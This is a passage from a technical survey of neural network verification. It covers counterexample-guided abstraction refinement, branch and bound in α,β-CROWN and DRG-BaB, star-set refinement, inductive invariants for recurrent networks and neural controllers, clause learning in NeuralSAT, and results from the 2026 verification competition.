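Verifiers can have bugs, so some produce a proof that a separate program can check, as the hardware competition requires. Merging complicates this because a proof about the merged network doesn't by itself prove anything about the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two independent proofs, one that the merged network is safe and one that it over-approximates the original.

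They design this for Marabou, which can already produce proofs, and for CORA's merging method, which does not need the four classes. CORA removes neurons with similar ranges and adds an interval to each neuron in the next layer to cover their possible contributions. For example, if three removed neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, their total contribution is between −0.55 and −0.45. A checker can verify the merges layer by layer with such arithmetic.

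Marabou's proofs record every case split and can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a proof about a smaller network should be much shorter. Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress and have not yet measured how large the proofs are or how long they take to check.

### When the loop pays

All these methods help only if the loop stops well before it has rebuilt the original network. Ostrovsky and colleagues say this of their own approach, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that repeated refinement can take longer than checking the original network directly.

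The objection is more serious when verification time grows slowly with each added neuron. If each neuron doubles the verifier's time, all the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so even a loop that rebuilds the whole network takes only about twice as long as a direct check. If each neuron adds just 1%, the earlier rounds can take up to 100 times as long as the last. Starting with the smallest possible network makes sense in the first case but is a mistake in the second, which may partly explain why the two ACAS Xu comparisons disagree about which starting network is best.

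Another disadvantage of CEGAR-NN is that fully undoing its merges restores the copied network, which has up to four times as many neurons as the original. In Liu and colleagues' measurements with the coarsest start, CEGAR-NN began with at most 24 hidden neurons and ended with averages of 684 to 828, even on the problems it solved. NARv, a method of the same kind, did not have this problem on the same networks, and its final abstractions had between 10% and 30% fewer hidden neurons than the original.

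The results also suggest which queries suit abstraction. If a property is true by a wide margin, a coarse network may be enough to prove it. If the margin is small, the loop has to remove most of the error, as with the robot arm. If the property is false, no abstraction can prove it, and the loop continues until it finds a real counterexample. Tools could save computation by keeping facts from one round to the next, but the early versions of CEGAR-NN started each query afresh.

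Merging may not help a verifier that already calculates good bounds, because properties with a wide margin are also the easiest to prove with bounds, as the CEGARETTE results illustrate. Liu and colleagues checked their merged networks only with Marabou and Planet, an older complete verifier. They left verifiers based on bound calculation for future work and suggested trying them first on easy problems. The published comparisons therefore show that merging can speed up Marabou and Planet, but not that it would help the fastest verifiers now available.

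Those verifiers mostly do not change the network's structure. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools. Marabou, NARv and CNN-Abs are not among them, although the ACAS Xu networks are still used as a benchmark. CORA came sixth. The winner was again α,β-CROWN, which keeps every neuron and over-approximates its activation function. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls this approach dataflow abstraction-refinement, in contrast to the structural kind that merges neurons, and applies CEGAR to it too.

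## Branch and bound as counterexample-guided refinement

α,β-CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines, calculates a bound on the output from them and, if the bound is too loose, splits a neuron into its two cases. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Jingyang Li, Fu Song and Guoqiang Li argue that this procedure is a form of CEGAR that has so far ignored its own counterexamples.

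### Straight lines around a ReLU

Suppose the input z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Two lines contain its output y = ReLU(z):

- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the line through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and
- y ≥ αz, where α is any slope from 0 to 1.

The bounds l and u determine the upper line, but the verifier can choose α, the slope of the lower line. The lower line is exact for negative z when α = 0 and for positive z when α = 1.

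The verifier starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To find an upper bound on the output, it replaces each unstable neuron with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear formula in the inputs to that layer. Those inputs are weighted sums of the neurons one layer earlier, so the verifier can repeat the substitution until only the network's own inputs remain. The maximum of a linear formula over a box is easy to find, because each input can be set to one end of its range. The verifier computes the bounds l and u for each hidden neuron in the same way.

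The running example is f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that the output is at most 1.6. The input of the first neuron is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. The second neuron is unstable and has the weight −1, so an upper bound on f needs its lower line:

f(x) ≤ x + 1 − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x.

The largest value is 2 − α, at x = 1. With α = 0 the bound is 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. But the true output at x = 1 is 1, so x = 1 is a spurious counterexample. With α = 1 the bound is 1, the true maximum, and any slope of at least 0.4 is enough for the proof. α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, which adjusts them all in small steps that tighten the bound. It can therefore prove the requirement without splitting.

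### Splitting a neuron

Splitting also works if α stays at 0. The verifier considers x ≥ 0, where f is always 1, separately from x ≤ 0, where f is x + 1. The maximum of x + 1 over the whole box is still 2, but it occurs at an input outside the second case, so the verifier must also apply the constraint x ≤ 0 when it bounds x + 1.

This is the purpose of β, a multiplier that is never negative. If x ≤ 0, then −βx is never negative either, and adding it to the formula gives a valid upper bound:

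f(x) = x + 1 ≤ x + 1 − βx = 1 + (1 − β)x.

With β = 1 the bound is 1. α,β-CROWN adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps too.

In a network with a single input, the verifier could cut the box at 0. In an image classifier, however, one neuron's input may depend on thousands of pixels, so requiring that input to be negative cuts the box at an angle or along a bent surface. The pieces are no longer boxes, but the multipliers let the verifier use the condition without describing their shape.

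The search works as it does with input boxes, except that the verifier splits a neuron in each subproblem it cannot yet prove. Different branches can split different neurons, much as lazy abstraction uses different predicates in different parts of a program.

The number of subproblems depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits. BaBSR, a widely used rule, uses numbers the verifier already has to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. FSB instead tries out candidate splits and measures the improvement, which usually leads to better choices but takes more computation per split.

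### A counterexample from the failed bound

The branch-and-bound loop has the main parts of CEGAR. The relaxed network is the abstraction, the bound calculation checks it, and a split refines it. Li, Song and Li object that the usual rules choose which neuron to split by the width of its range or its average influence over the whole region. A failed bound also identifies an input at which the relaxed network violates the property, and they call this refinement "blind" because it ignores that input.

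Suppose the property is m(x) > 0, where m measures the safety margin. Bound propagation produces a linear lower bound, m(x) ≥ w·x + b. If this bound is not positive everywhere, its lowest point over the input box is the counterexample x*. For each input k, with range from l_k to u_k,

- x*_k = l_k if w_k ≥ 0, and
- x*_k = u_k if w_k < 0.

For f, the margin is 1.6 − f(x). With α = 0, its lower bound is 0.6 − x, so w = −1 and x* = 1. At x*, the relaxed margin is −0.4 and the real margin is 0.6.

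Li, Song and Li built this into α,β-CROWN and called the result DRG-BaB. When a bound fails to prove the property, DRG-BaB runs the real network on x*. If the output violates the property, DRG-BaB reports x* as a genuine counterexample. Otherwise, it uses x* to choose a neuron to split.

They considered two other ways to find x*. A linear programming solver could find the worst point of the relaxed network exactly, but such solvers mostly run on the CPU and would delay the thousands of subproblems that the GPU processes at once. A gradient-based attack is faster, but if it fails it returns an input that satisfies the property, which does not help locate the error in the relaxation. The formula above takes almost no extra computation because the verifier has already computed w.

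The formula always gives a corner of the input box and does not enforce the conditions from earlier splits, so x* may lie outside the subproblem. In f, for example, x* is 1 in the case x ≤ 0 if β is still below 1. A violation at such a point would still be genuine, since the point belongs to the original box, but a loose relaxation there may have little to do with why the current subproblem is hard.

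Splitting a neuron also does not guarantee that the counterexample disappears, unlike refinement in CEGAR for circuits. It makes only that neuron exact, and the errors in the others may still be enough to violate the property at x*.

DRG-BaB nevertheless fits the intermediate definition of CEGAR, which requires refinement to enlarge what the abstraction can express. A split adds a distinction between negative and nonnegative inputs to a neuron, which the relaxed network lacked. Adjusting a slope replaces one true inequality with a more useful one but adds no distinction, so in this respect it is closer to PDR, which refines its frames without changing their vocabulary. Ordinary branch and bound also adds distinctions, but it uses only the fact that the proof failed, so it resembles what Pulina and Tacchella call counterexample-triggered refinement.

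### Choosing a neuron by its error

DRG-BaB splits the unstable neuron with the highest product of two numbers. The first is the size of the neuron's coefficient A in the formula for the margin, which measures how strongly the neuron affects the bound. The second is the gap at x* between the neuron's upper line and its true output.

If A is positive, the score is zero. The lower bound on the margin then uses the neuron's lower line, and Li, Song and Li reason that the verifier can reduce the resulting error by adjusting α. The upper line has no adjustable slope, so only a split or a narrower range for z can tighten it. In f, the coefficient of ReLU(x) in the margin is +1, so the only unstable neuron scores zero. This is reasonable because a better slope is enough to prove the property.

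Their main example compares two neurons with equal influence on the bound.

| Neuron | Range of z | z at x* | Upper line | True output | Gap at x* | Gap at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | −2 to 18 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Narrow | −4 to 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A rule based on width would split the wide neuron, although the narrow one contributes twice as much error at the counterexample. This is a good argument against using width but a weaker one for using the counterexample, because comparing the neurons' largest gaps (last column) would also select the narrow one. The gap is always largest at z = 0, where it is −lu/(u − l). The counterexample would change the decision if, for instance, the narrow neuron's input at x* were 3, because its gap would then be only 0.5 and splitting the wide neuron would remove more of the error.

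### Results on image classifiers

Li, Song and Li tested DRG-BaB on three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and one for handwritten digits. The table gives the mean number of branches and mean time per problem.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
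| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| Digits | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

Most of the problems for the Deep network were easy. BaBSR's median was one branch and DRG-BaB's was zero, so a few hard problems account for nearly all of BaBSR's mean. DRG-BaB reduced the mean number of branches by a factor of about 200 but saved only 28% of the time, because both methods spent most of their time on work other than branching.

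On the Wide network, DRG-BaB's median was four branches and BaBSR's was five, and DRG-BaB needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the problems. But DRG-BaB's mean was more than 50% higher than BaBSR's, and it timed out on 4% of the problems, compared with BaBSR's 3%. With about 100 problems per network, a single run that explores a million branches before timing out adds 10,000 to the mean. DRG-BaB therefore seems slightly better on typical problems for this network, but its performance on the hardest ones is uncertain.

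FSB, which does not use the counterexample, had the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks. Li, Song and Li treat it as a reference point rather than a direct competitor because trying out splits takes extra computation and memory. FSB still had the lowest mean time on every network except Deep. Its extra work per split saved time on the harder problems, but DRG-BaB had lower median times on all four networks.

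### How much the counterexample contributes

Li, Song and Li also replaced parts of the score to find out which mattered. Three versions measured a neuron's influence by its coefficient A in the relaxed network, and a fourth used the gradient of the real network. The table gives the mean number of branches.

| Influence taken from | Gap measured at | Deep | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed network | The counterexample | 8 | 52,884 |
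| Relaxed network | The centre of the region | 11 | 79,847 |
| Relaxed network | z = 0 for every neuron | 11,385 | 96,097 |
| Real network | The counterexample | 310,939 | 695,209 |

On the Deep network, the centre of the region worked almost as well as the counterexample, so nearly all of the improvement over BaBSR, from 1,699 branches to 11, came from other parts of the method. On the Wide network, using the counterexample instead of the centre reduced the mean by about a third. But BaBSR needed only 33,533 branches there without a counterexample, and the medians of the three versions that used the relaxed network were all three or four.

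The version in the bottom row used the same counterexample and did far worse than any other. One reason is that a ReLU neuron with a negative input has a gradient of zero, so this version misses neurons that are inactive at x* even if their relaxation is very loose. A counterexample helps little here without a good measure of how much each neuron's error affects the bound.

Ignoring errors in the lower line had a much larger effect. Li, Song and Li compared DRG-BaB with a version that counted the gaps on both sides. The mean number of branches fell from 43,855 with the two-sided version to 578 with DRG-BaB on the Base network, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 976 to 9 on Deep. These averages cover only problems that both versions solved, so they are not directly comparable with the other results. Still, they suggest that DRG-BaB benefits more from dividing the work between splitting and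 slope adjustment than from using the counterexample. It would be informative to test BaBSR with the same one-sided rule.

### Refinement with star sets

Li, Song and Li were not the first to use a spurious counterexample to refine a numerical relaxation. Several earlier tools did so with star sets. A star set consists of a centre plus weighted sums of fixed vectors, where the weights must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Applying a layer's weight matrix and biases changes only the centre and the vectors. At an unstable ReLU, the tool has two options:

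- The exact option divides the star into two, one for each case of the ReLU. In the worst case, the number of stars doubles at every unstable neuron.
- The approximate option keeps one star and adds a variable y for the neuron's output, with the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These describe a triangle around the ReLU function.

The triangle includes both extreme lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, so the tool doesn't have to choose between them. For f, the output is x + 1 − y, where y is at least 0 and at least x. The second bound keeps the output from exceeding 1, so the approximate star proves the property immediately. This precision takes a lot of computation in larger networks because every unstable neuron adds a variable, and the tool must solve linear programs to find the ranges of later neurons.

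Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, begin with the approximate option for every neuron. If the set of outputs overlaps the unsafe set, their tool picks a random point in the overlap as a target and searches for an input that produces it. The search generates a cloud of inputs around a starting point, moves to the one whose output is closest to the target, and repeats. If the search finds no real violation, the tool takes the input whose output came closest and calculates how relevant each neuron is to that output. It combines each neuron's relevance with the area of its triangle to choose which neurons to treat exactly, then runs the analysis once more.

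They tested two versions on nine pairs of a collision-avoidance network and a true property that the approximate analysis could not prove. Each version treated six neurons exactly. Because the search is random, they ran every test ten times. One version succeeded in 58 of its 90 runs and the other in 55. Their older method, which also refines six neurons but uses no counterexample, proved all nine properties in similar time.

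Demarchi and Guidotti attribute the difference mainly to timing. The older method chooses neurons layer by layer and recalculates the triangles after each refinement, whereas the new versions choose all six neurons in advance. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the counterexample, but it illustrates a difficulty for any method that refines several neurons after a single failure, since refining one neuron can change how much error the others cause.

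Link's bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen, *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (2025), co-supervised by László Antal, follows the original CEGAR more closely. Link's tool takes a point in the unsafe part of the output and traces it back through the approximate steps until it finds the one that introduced it. The tool then replaces that step with the exact option and continues from there. Like the replay by Clarke and colleagues, this search locates the exact point where a spurious path breaks, but it runs backwards.

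Link compared the method with a fully exact analysis on eight networks that control a drone's height. Each of the 12 inputs could change by up to 0.01, and the time limit was one hour. CEGAR was faster on three of the networks. On one, it took 87 seconds instead of 159, and on another, it finished in 26 minutes while the exact analysis did not finish within the limit. CEGAR was slower on the other five, sometimes by a factor of three. When the inputs could change by up to 0.1, CEGAR finished none of the networks and the exact analysis finished one.

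Tracing took the most time. On one network, CEGAR took more than twice as long as the exact analysis, even though it made only 45 checks to the exact analysis's 88. Each approximate neuron adds a variable and further conditions to the star, which makes every check harder for the SMT solver. DRG-BaB avoids this computation because it obtains its counterexample from a formula, but it only estimates which neuron is responsible.

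nnenum, a tool that Stanley Bak introduced in 2021, avoids tracing altogether. As Link describes it, the method refines the first approximate step, whether or not that step caused the failure. An early refinement can tighten everything that follows, which may explain why such a simple rule can work. Link did not run the two methods against each other.

Li, Song and Li cite the paper by Demarchi and Guidotti and a 2025 paper by Antal, Link and Ábrahám on CEGAR with star sets, but list both among the methods that build a smaller network. The star-set methods described here keep the network's structure and refine the approximation of its neurons, as DRG-BaB does. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is another precedent, and is about reusing the results for one network to verify a similar one. The new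 element in DRG-BaB is therefore obtaining a counterexample with little enough computation to guide every split on a GPU, rather than the use of counterexamples in general.

### The leading verifiers

Huan Zhang's team won its fourth competition in a row in 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). The team, which develops α,β-CROWN, won again in 2025 and 2026, bringing its streak to six. In 2026 it scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main track. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools that year again combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

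vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, well ahead of PyRAT with 1,814. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines adjustable slopes and star sets with its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. Bak's older nnenum, which runs on the CPU, came eleventh of 13. Its rank says little about its refinement strategy, because the organisers recorded 58 answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and an incorrect answer costs as much as 15 correct ones earn.

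A deliberately simple entry gives a rough idea of how much the splitting matters. SuperSimple searches for violations with a gradient-based attack, then tries to prove the property with the same library of linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses, including adjustable slopes. It never splits a neuron or an input. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the main track:

| | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
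|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 1,182 | 1,007 |
| Properties proved | 1,982 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting does not account for the whole gap, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and had results for fewer benchmarks. Even so, the contrast fits how these tools work, since an attack can find many violations directly, while a proof has to cover the entire region and often needs refinement.

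α,β-CROWN has also improved its refinement without changing how it selects neurons. Kaulen and colleagues include the team's description of Clip-and-Verify, a technique added in 2025 that removes parts of a subproblem already known to be safe and uses what remains to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. On one group of control problems, it reduced both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half.

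For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make their robustness provable, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it still timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, including 14% of the problems for the worst network. The problems that timed out would be a harder test of DRG-BaB than those Li, Song and Li used, where BaBSR's median number of branches never exceeded 52.

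## Inductive invariants and learned facts in neural network verification

CEGAR needed few changes to work on neural networks. PDR is harder to transfer because its proofs use induction over one repeated step, which a feedforward network lacks. Bounds on successive layers loosely resemble frames, since each over-approximates what the network can compute up to that point. But a verifier cannot push a clause about one layer's neurons forward to the next layer, and it does not need two frames to coincide.

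PDR also uses clauses over Boolean variables, whereas neurons take real values. Running time is another problem, because IC3 relies on large numbers of trivial queries, while a single exact query about a network can take hours.

These obstacles do not apply everywhere. Recurrent networks and networks that control a machine repeat a step. In a feedforward network, each ReLU neuron is either active (passing its input on) or inactive, which gives a verifier Boolean variables to build clauses from. Researchers have used both facts, though mostly without starting from PDR.

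### Invariants for recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some values, its memory, from each step to the next. One way to verify it is unrolling, which copies the network once per step to produce an ordinary feedforward network, but a 100-step sequence then requires a network about 100 times as large. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, replace the copies with an inductive invariant.

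Jacoby and colleagues give the example of a network with one memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step, the network reads a number x between −3 and 3, outputs ReLU(m + x), and stores that output as the new m. The output must stay below 16 for the first five steps. To verify this, they build a feedforward network for a single step, with x, m and the time t as inputs, and add the condition m ≤ 3(t − 1). At the fifth step, m is then at most 12 and the output at most 15, so the property holds.

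The condition m ≤ 3(t − 1) needs the same two checks as an invariant of a circuit. It holds at the start, when t = 1 and m = 0. For the induction step, the verifier assumes the condition holds at step t and checks that the new memory value cannot exceed 3t. This check is another query about the single-step network, whose size does not depend on the length of the sequence.

The tool RnnVerify looks for upper bounds of the form m ≤ α(t − 1) and similar lower bounds. With one memory value, a binary search is enough to find α. α is too small if the induction check fails, and too large if the check succeeds but the bound does not prove the property. In the example, any α with 3 ≤ α < 3.25 works.

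If several memory values affect each other, loosening one bound can invalidate another. PDR deals with such dependencies by allowing clauses to hold for a limited number of steps. RnnVerify instead gives all the bounds for a layer to an optimisation solver to find values that are consistent with each other. If these do not prove the property, RnnVerify requires slightly tighter bounds. It does not use the counterexample to decide how to tighten them.

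The bounds resemble PDR's frames because each value of t gives an over-approximation of the memory after t − 1 steps. PDR finishes when two frames coincide, and its proof then covers runs of any length. A bound with a positive α keeps growing, so RnnVerify proves a property only for a fixed number of steps. In the example, no constant bound is correct, because repeated inputs of 3 increase m without limit.

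Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each, using 25 fixed inputs and every sequence length from 2 to 20. For each property, RnnVerify checked whether changing the input values by up to 0.01 could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first. It proved 1,919 of the 2,850 properties, or 67%, with a median time of 5.4 seconds. The other 931 were inconclusive, so the network may be vulnerable or the invariant may be too weak. On a smaller network, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds on a 180-step query, while RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, did not finish in 24 hours.

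RnnVerify generally proved fewer properties for longer sequences. Jacoby and colleagues explain that its bounds keep growing with time, whereas the neurons' values usually do not. A constant bound might therefore work better for many of these networks, and it could cover sequences of any length. However, the only constant bound the template α(t − 1) can express is zero.

### Invariants for neural controllers

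A neural controller reads the state s of a system and chooses an action a. The environment then determines the next state s′. To show that a candidate invariant F is closed under this combined step, one must prove

F(s) ∧ a = N(s) ∧ E(s, a, s′) ⇒ F(s′),

where N is the network and E describes the environment. SMT solvers have trouble with large networks, while network verifiers usually cannot handle the environment. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divide the work between them by introducing a bridge predicate B:

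- F(s) ∧ a = N(s) ⇒ B(s, a), which a network verifier checks, and
- B(s, a) ∧ E(s, a, s′) ⇒ F(s′), which an SMT solver checks.

The bridge has to relate actions to states. Suppose a counter must stay between 0 and 3, and the network outputs −1 to increase it by 1 and 1 to reset it to 0. A bridge that records only the two possible outputs would allow −1 at state 3, which leads to 4. To prove that the counter stays in range, the bridge must also record that the network always outputs 1 at state 3.

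Zhou and Tripakis build the bridge from boxes of states, starting with one that covers all of F. Bound propagation gives the range of actions for a box, and the SMT solver Z3 checks where those actions can lead. If every next state is in F, the box is finished. If every next state is outside F, the candidate is not inductive. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the box along each dimension and tries again. This resembles the specification-guided splitting of 2018, with inductiveness as the specification, and it also scales poorly to many dimensions.

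They tested the method on controllers that move an object through a two-dimensional maze. The table compares it with giving the whole condition to Z3, for an environment without randomness.

| Network | Z3 alone | With a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 32 neurons | 52 s | 0.73 s |
| 2 layers of 56 neurons | 1,204 s | 0.42 s |
| 2 layers of 64 neurons | over 1 hour | 0.76 s |
| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | over 1 hour | 1.94 s |

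Across nine network sizes and two versions of the maze, the method proved 17 candidates inductive and refuted one. No run took more than six seconds. Tools that calculate reachable states step by step could also verify many of these controllers, but only for a limited number of steps.

Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate invariant, a rectangle slightly smaller than the safe region, whereas PDR is designed to find a suitable one. When their algorithm refuted a candidate, it stopped and returned a box of states that all leave the rectangle in one step. The system may still be safe in this case, and PDR would continue by trying to show that these states are unreachable and exclude them from the invariant.

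Query time alone would not rule out PDR for controllers this small. The slowest run made 920 calls to Z3 and the network verifier in 5.2 seconds, or about six milliseconds per call. At that rate, IC3's circuit proof, which made 753,335 queries in three minutes, would have taken a little over an hour. But the maze has only two state variables, and each call to the network verifier calculated bounds rather than an exact answer.

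Some methods find invariants automatically. Zhou and Tripakis report that Amir, Schapira and Katz inferred simple ones in 2021 for controllers of communication networks, using special features of those systems. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) presents an algorithm for finding control invariant sets when a neural network models the system itself. From every state in such a set, at least one permitted action keeps the system in the set. Unlike an ordinary inductive invariant, a control invariant set does not depend on a particular controller.

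*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates the largest controlled invariant set from inside and outside with unions of boxes. The systems it studies combine a conventional model with a neural network that corrects the model's errors. The method divides the infinitely many control inputs into finitely many groups and tests one representative of each. Unlike PDR, which stops at any invariant that proves the property, it seeks the largest controlled invariant set.

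### The search for PDR on neural controllers

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to run IC3 or PDR directly on a neural controller. The closest approaches use predicate abstraction. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) abstracts the states that a neural policy can reach and uses a CEGAR loop for verification.

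*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* comes somewhat closer to PDR because it compares specialised methods with nuXmv, a general model checker whose engines include IC3. The policies are collections of decision trees, which are much faster to verify than neural policies. The specialised methods often outperformed the nuXmv encoding, but the two approaches complemented each other. This suggests that a general model checker can be useful for learned policies, at least when the policy is easy to translate into logic.

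*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that safety is undecidable for systems with ReLU controllers, even in trivial environments. It is also undecidable for networks that repeatedly process their own output. But safety is undecidable for programs with unbounded integers too, and IC3ia solves many such cases, so undecidability does not explain the lack of a similar tool for neural networks.

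Machine learning has influenced PDR more visibly than PDR has influenced neural controllers. Zhou and Hu use learning to choose how IC3 generalises. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* concerns neural certificates, trained networks that serve as part of a correctness proof for a hardware design. According to the paper, IC3 extended SAT-based safety checks to runs of any length but is weaker on liveness, which concerns what must eventually happen.

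### Property-directed verification of recurrent networks

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) seems from its title to have a more direct link to PDR. It covers networks that accept or reject sequences of symbols. The specification is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that accepts the permitted sequences. For example, it can require every opening tag in an XML document to have a matching closing tag somewhere after it. The network is correct if it accepts only sequences that the specification permits.

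Their method learns a second automaton, H, as a simplified model of the network. It uses Angluin's L* algorithm, which builds an automaton by testing whether the network accepts particular sequences. Each time L* proposes a new H, the method takes these steps:

1. Look for a sequence that H accepts and the specification forbids. If there is none, go to step 3.
2. Run the network on this sequence. If the network accepts it, report a violation. Otherwise, give the sequence to L*, which corrects H, and return to step 1.
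3. Sample random sequences and look for one that the network accepts and H rejects. If the sample contains one, use it to correct H and return to step 1. Otherwise, report that the property holds.

The test for spurious counterexamples resembles CEGAR, but H need not be an over-approximation, because it may reject sequences that the network accepts. A positive verdict is therefore only statistical. With the settings in the experiments, there is at least 99.95% confidence that a random sequence has less than a 0.05% chance of being a violation, so rare violations can escape detection. Some compromise is unavoidable, since even whether a recurrent network accepts any sequence at all is undecidable in general, a result included in Bollig's lecture notes.

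Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared the method with random sampling and with extracting a complete automaton before checking it. They trained 30 networks on randomly generated automata and tested 138 specifications, with a ten-minute limit for each.

| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of a violation | Average tests of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
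| Extraction first | 444 s | 30 | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was the fastest, but random sampling found more violations. At least 13 specifications therefore had a violation that the property-directed method missed, either by reporting that the property held or by running out of time. Extraction was slow because its goal was to imitate the whole network. Its final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method, which can stop as soon as a small H leads to a real violation.

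Short violations are also easier to interpret. If part of a violation follows a loop in H, repeating that part may produce more violations. In one case, the network wrongly accepted abce repeated n times and followed by e, for every n from 1 to 100. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such patterns for 81 of the 109 violations. PDR's generalisation, by contrast, extends one unreachable state to a larger set of unreachable states.

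Khmelnitsky and colleagues use "property-directed" to mean only that the property guides the learning. They trace the idea to black-box checking, a combination of model checking and testing that Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis published in 2002. They cite CEGAR but not IC3 or PDR, and their method has no frames, inductive clauses or proof obligations.

### Clauses about active and inactive neurons

The closest counterparts to PDR's learned clauses are in verifiers for feedforward networks. Suppose a verifier proves a property for all inputs that make neurons 1 and 3 inactive. Any violation must then satisfy the clause "neuron 1 or neuron 3 is active". SAT solvers learned clauses from failed branches in the 1990s, long before PDR, so this similarity does not show that neural network verifiers took the idea from PDR.

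Such a clause is useless in the search that produced it. If the verifier split neuron 1 and then neuron 3, every remaining branch has at least one of the two neurons active, so it already satisfies the clause. To benefit from the clause, the verifier must shorten it or use it in a search with a different order of splits.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a tool that combines clause learning with restarts. NeuralSAT uses a Boolean variable to represent whether each neuron is active, and tests combinations of these variables' values with linear programming and bound propagation. When a branch fails, it traces the deductions that led to the conflict and learns a clause from them. If a later branch makes all but one literal of a clause false, NeuralSAT can set the remaining literal to true without splitting. After 300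 branches or 50 seconds, it can restart and branch on neurons in a different order, keeping the clauses it has learned.

On 60 difficult image-classification problems, restarts increased the number of proofs from 38 to 58. Duong and colleagues attribute this to the combination of restarts and learned clauses, but they did not test restarts that discard the clauses, so a new order of neurons might have helped on its own. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems without this kind of clause learning.

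The size of the clauses is not strong evidence either. For the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the clauses had 16 literals on average. Duong and colleagues point out that such a clause can exclude 2^62,448 combinations. This is only one in 65,536 of all combinations, the same share that a single branch covers after 16 splits.

Later work continued in this direction. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents VeriStable, a tool that adapts NeuralSAT's search. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver that combines learning with relaxations, exact checks and splitting.

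### Keeping facts after a refinement

CEGAR-NN originally discarded all its earlier results whenever it refined a merged network. The method in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) keeps some of them. Suppose the verifier finds no violation while a merged inc neuron v is active, and refinement then splits v into v1 and v2. The method can then rule out any violation in which v1 and v2 are both active.

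This follows because v is active whenever v1 and v2 both are, and merging never lowers the output. A violation with both neurons active would therefore have appeared in the merged network with v active. The same argument seems to support a stronger fact, that neither neuron can be active in a violation, because v is active whenever either is.

The tool can use the clause only if the searches of the two networks have made matching splits in the same layer and all earlier ones. The verifier must also have already fixed every inc neuron in the layers after v as active and every dec neuron there as inactive. IC3ia, by contrast, keeps all its clauses after a refinement and needs no such conditions to do so.

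Elboher and colleagues compared the tool with the earlier version on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of two hours each. Timeouts fell from 125 to 102. The new tool was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, ignoring differences of up to five seconds. It visited an average of 5.6 points in the search tree, compared with 7.2 for the earlier version. Both versions visited so few points that there was little search to avoid, and managing the clauses took 82 of the average 885 seconds.

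### Cuts inferred from verified branches

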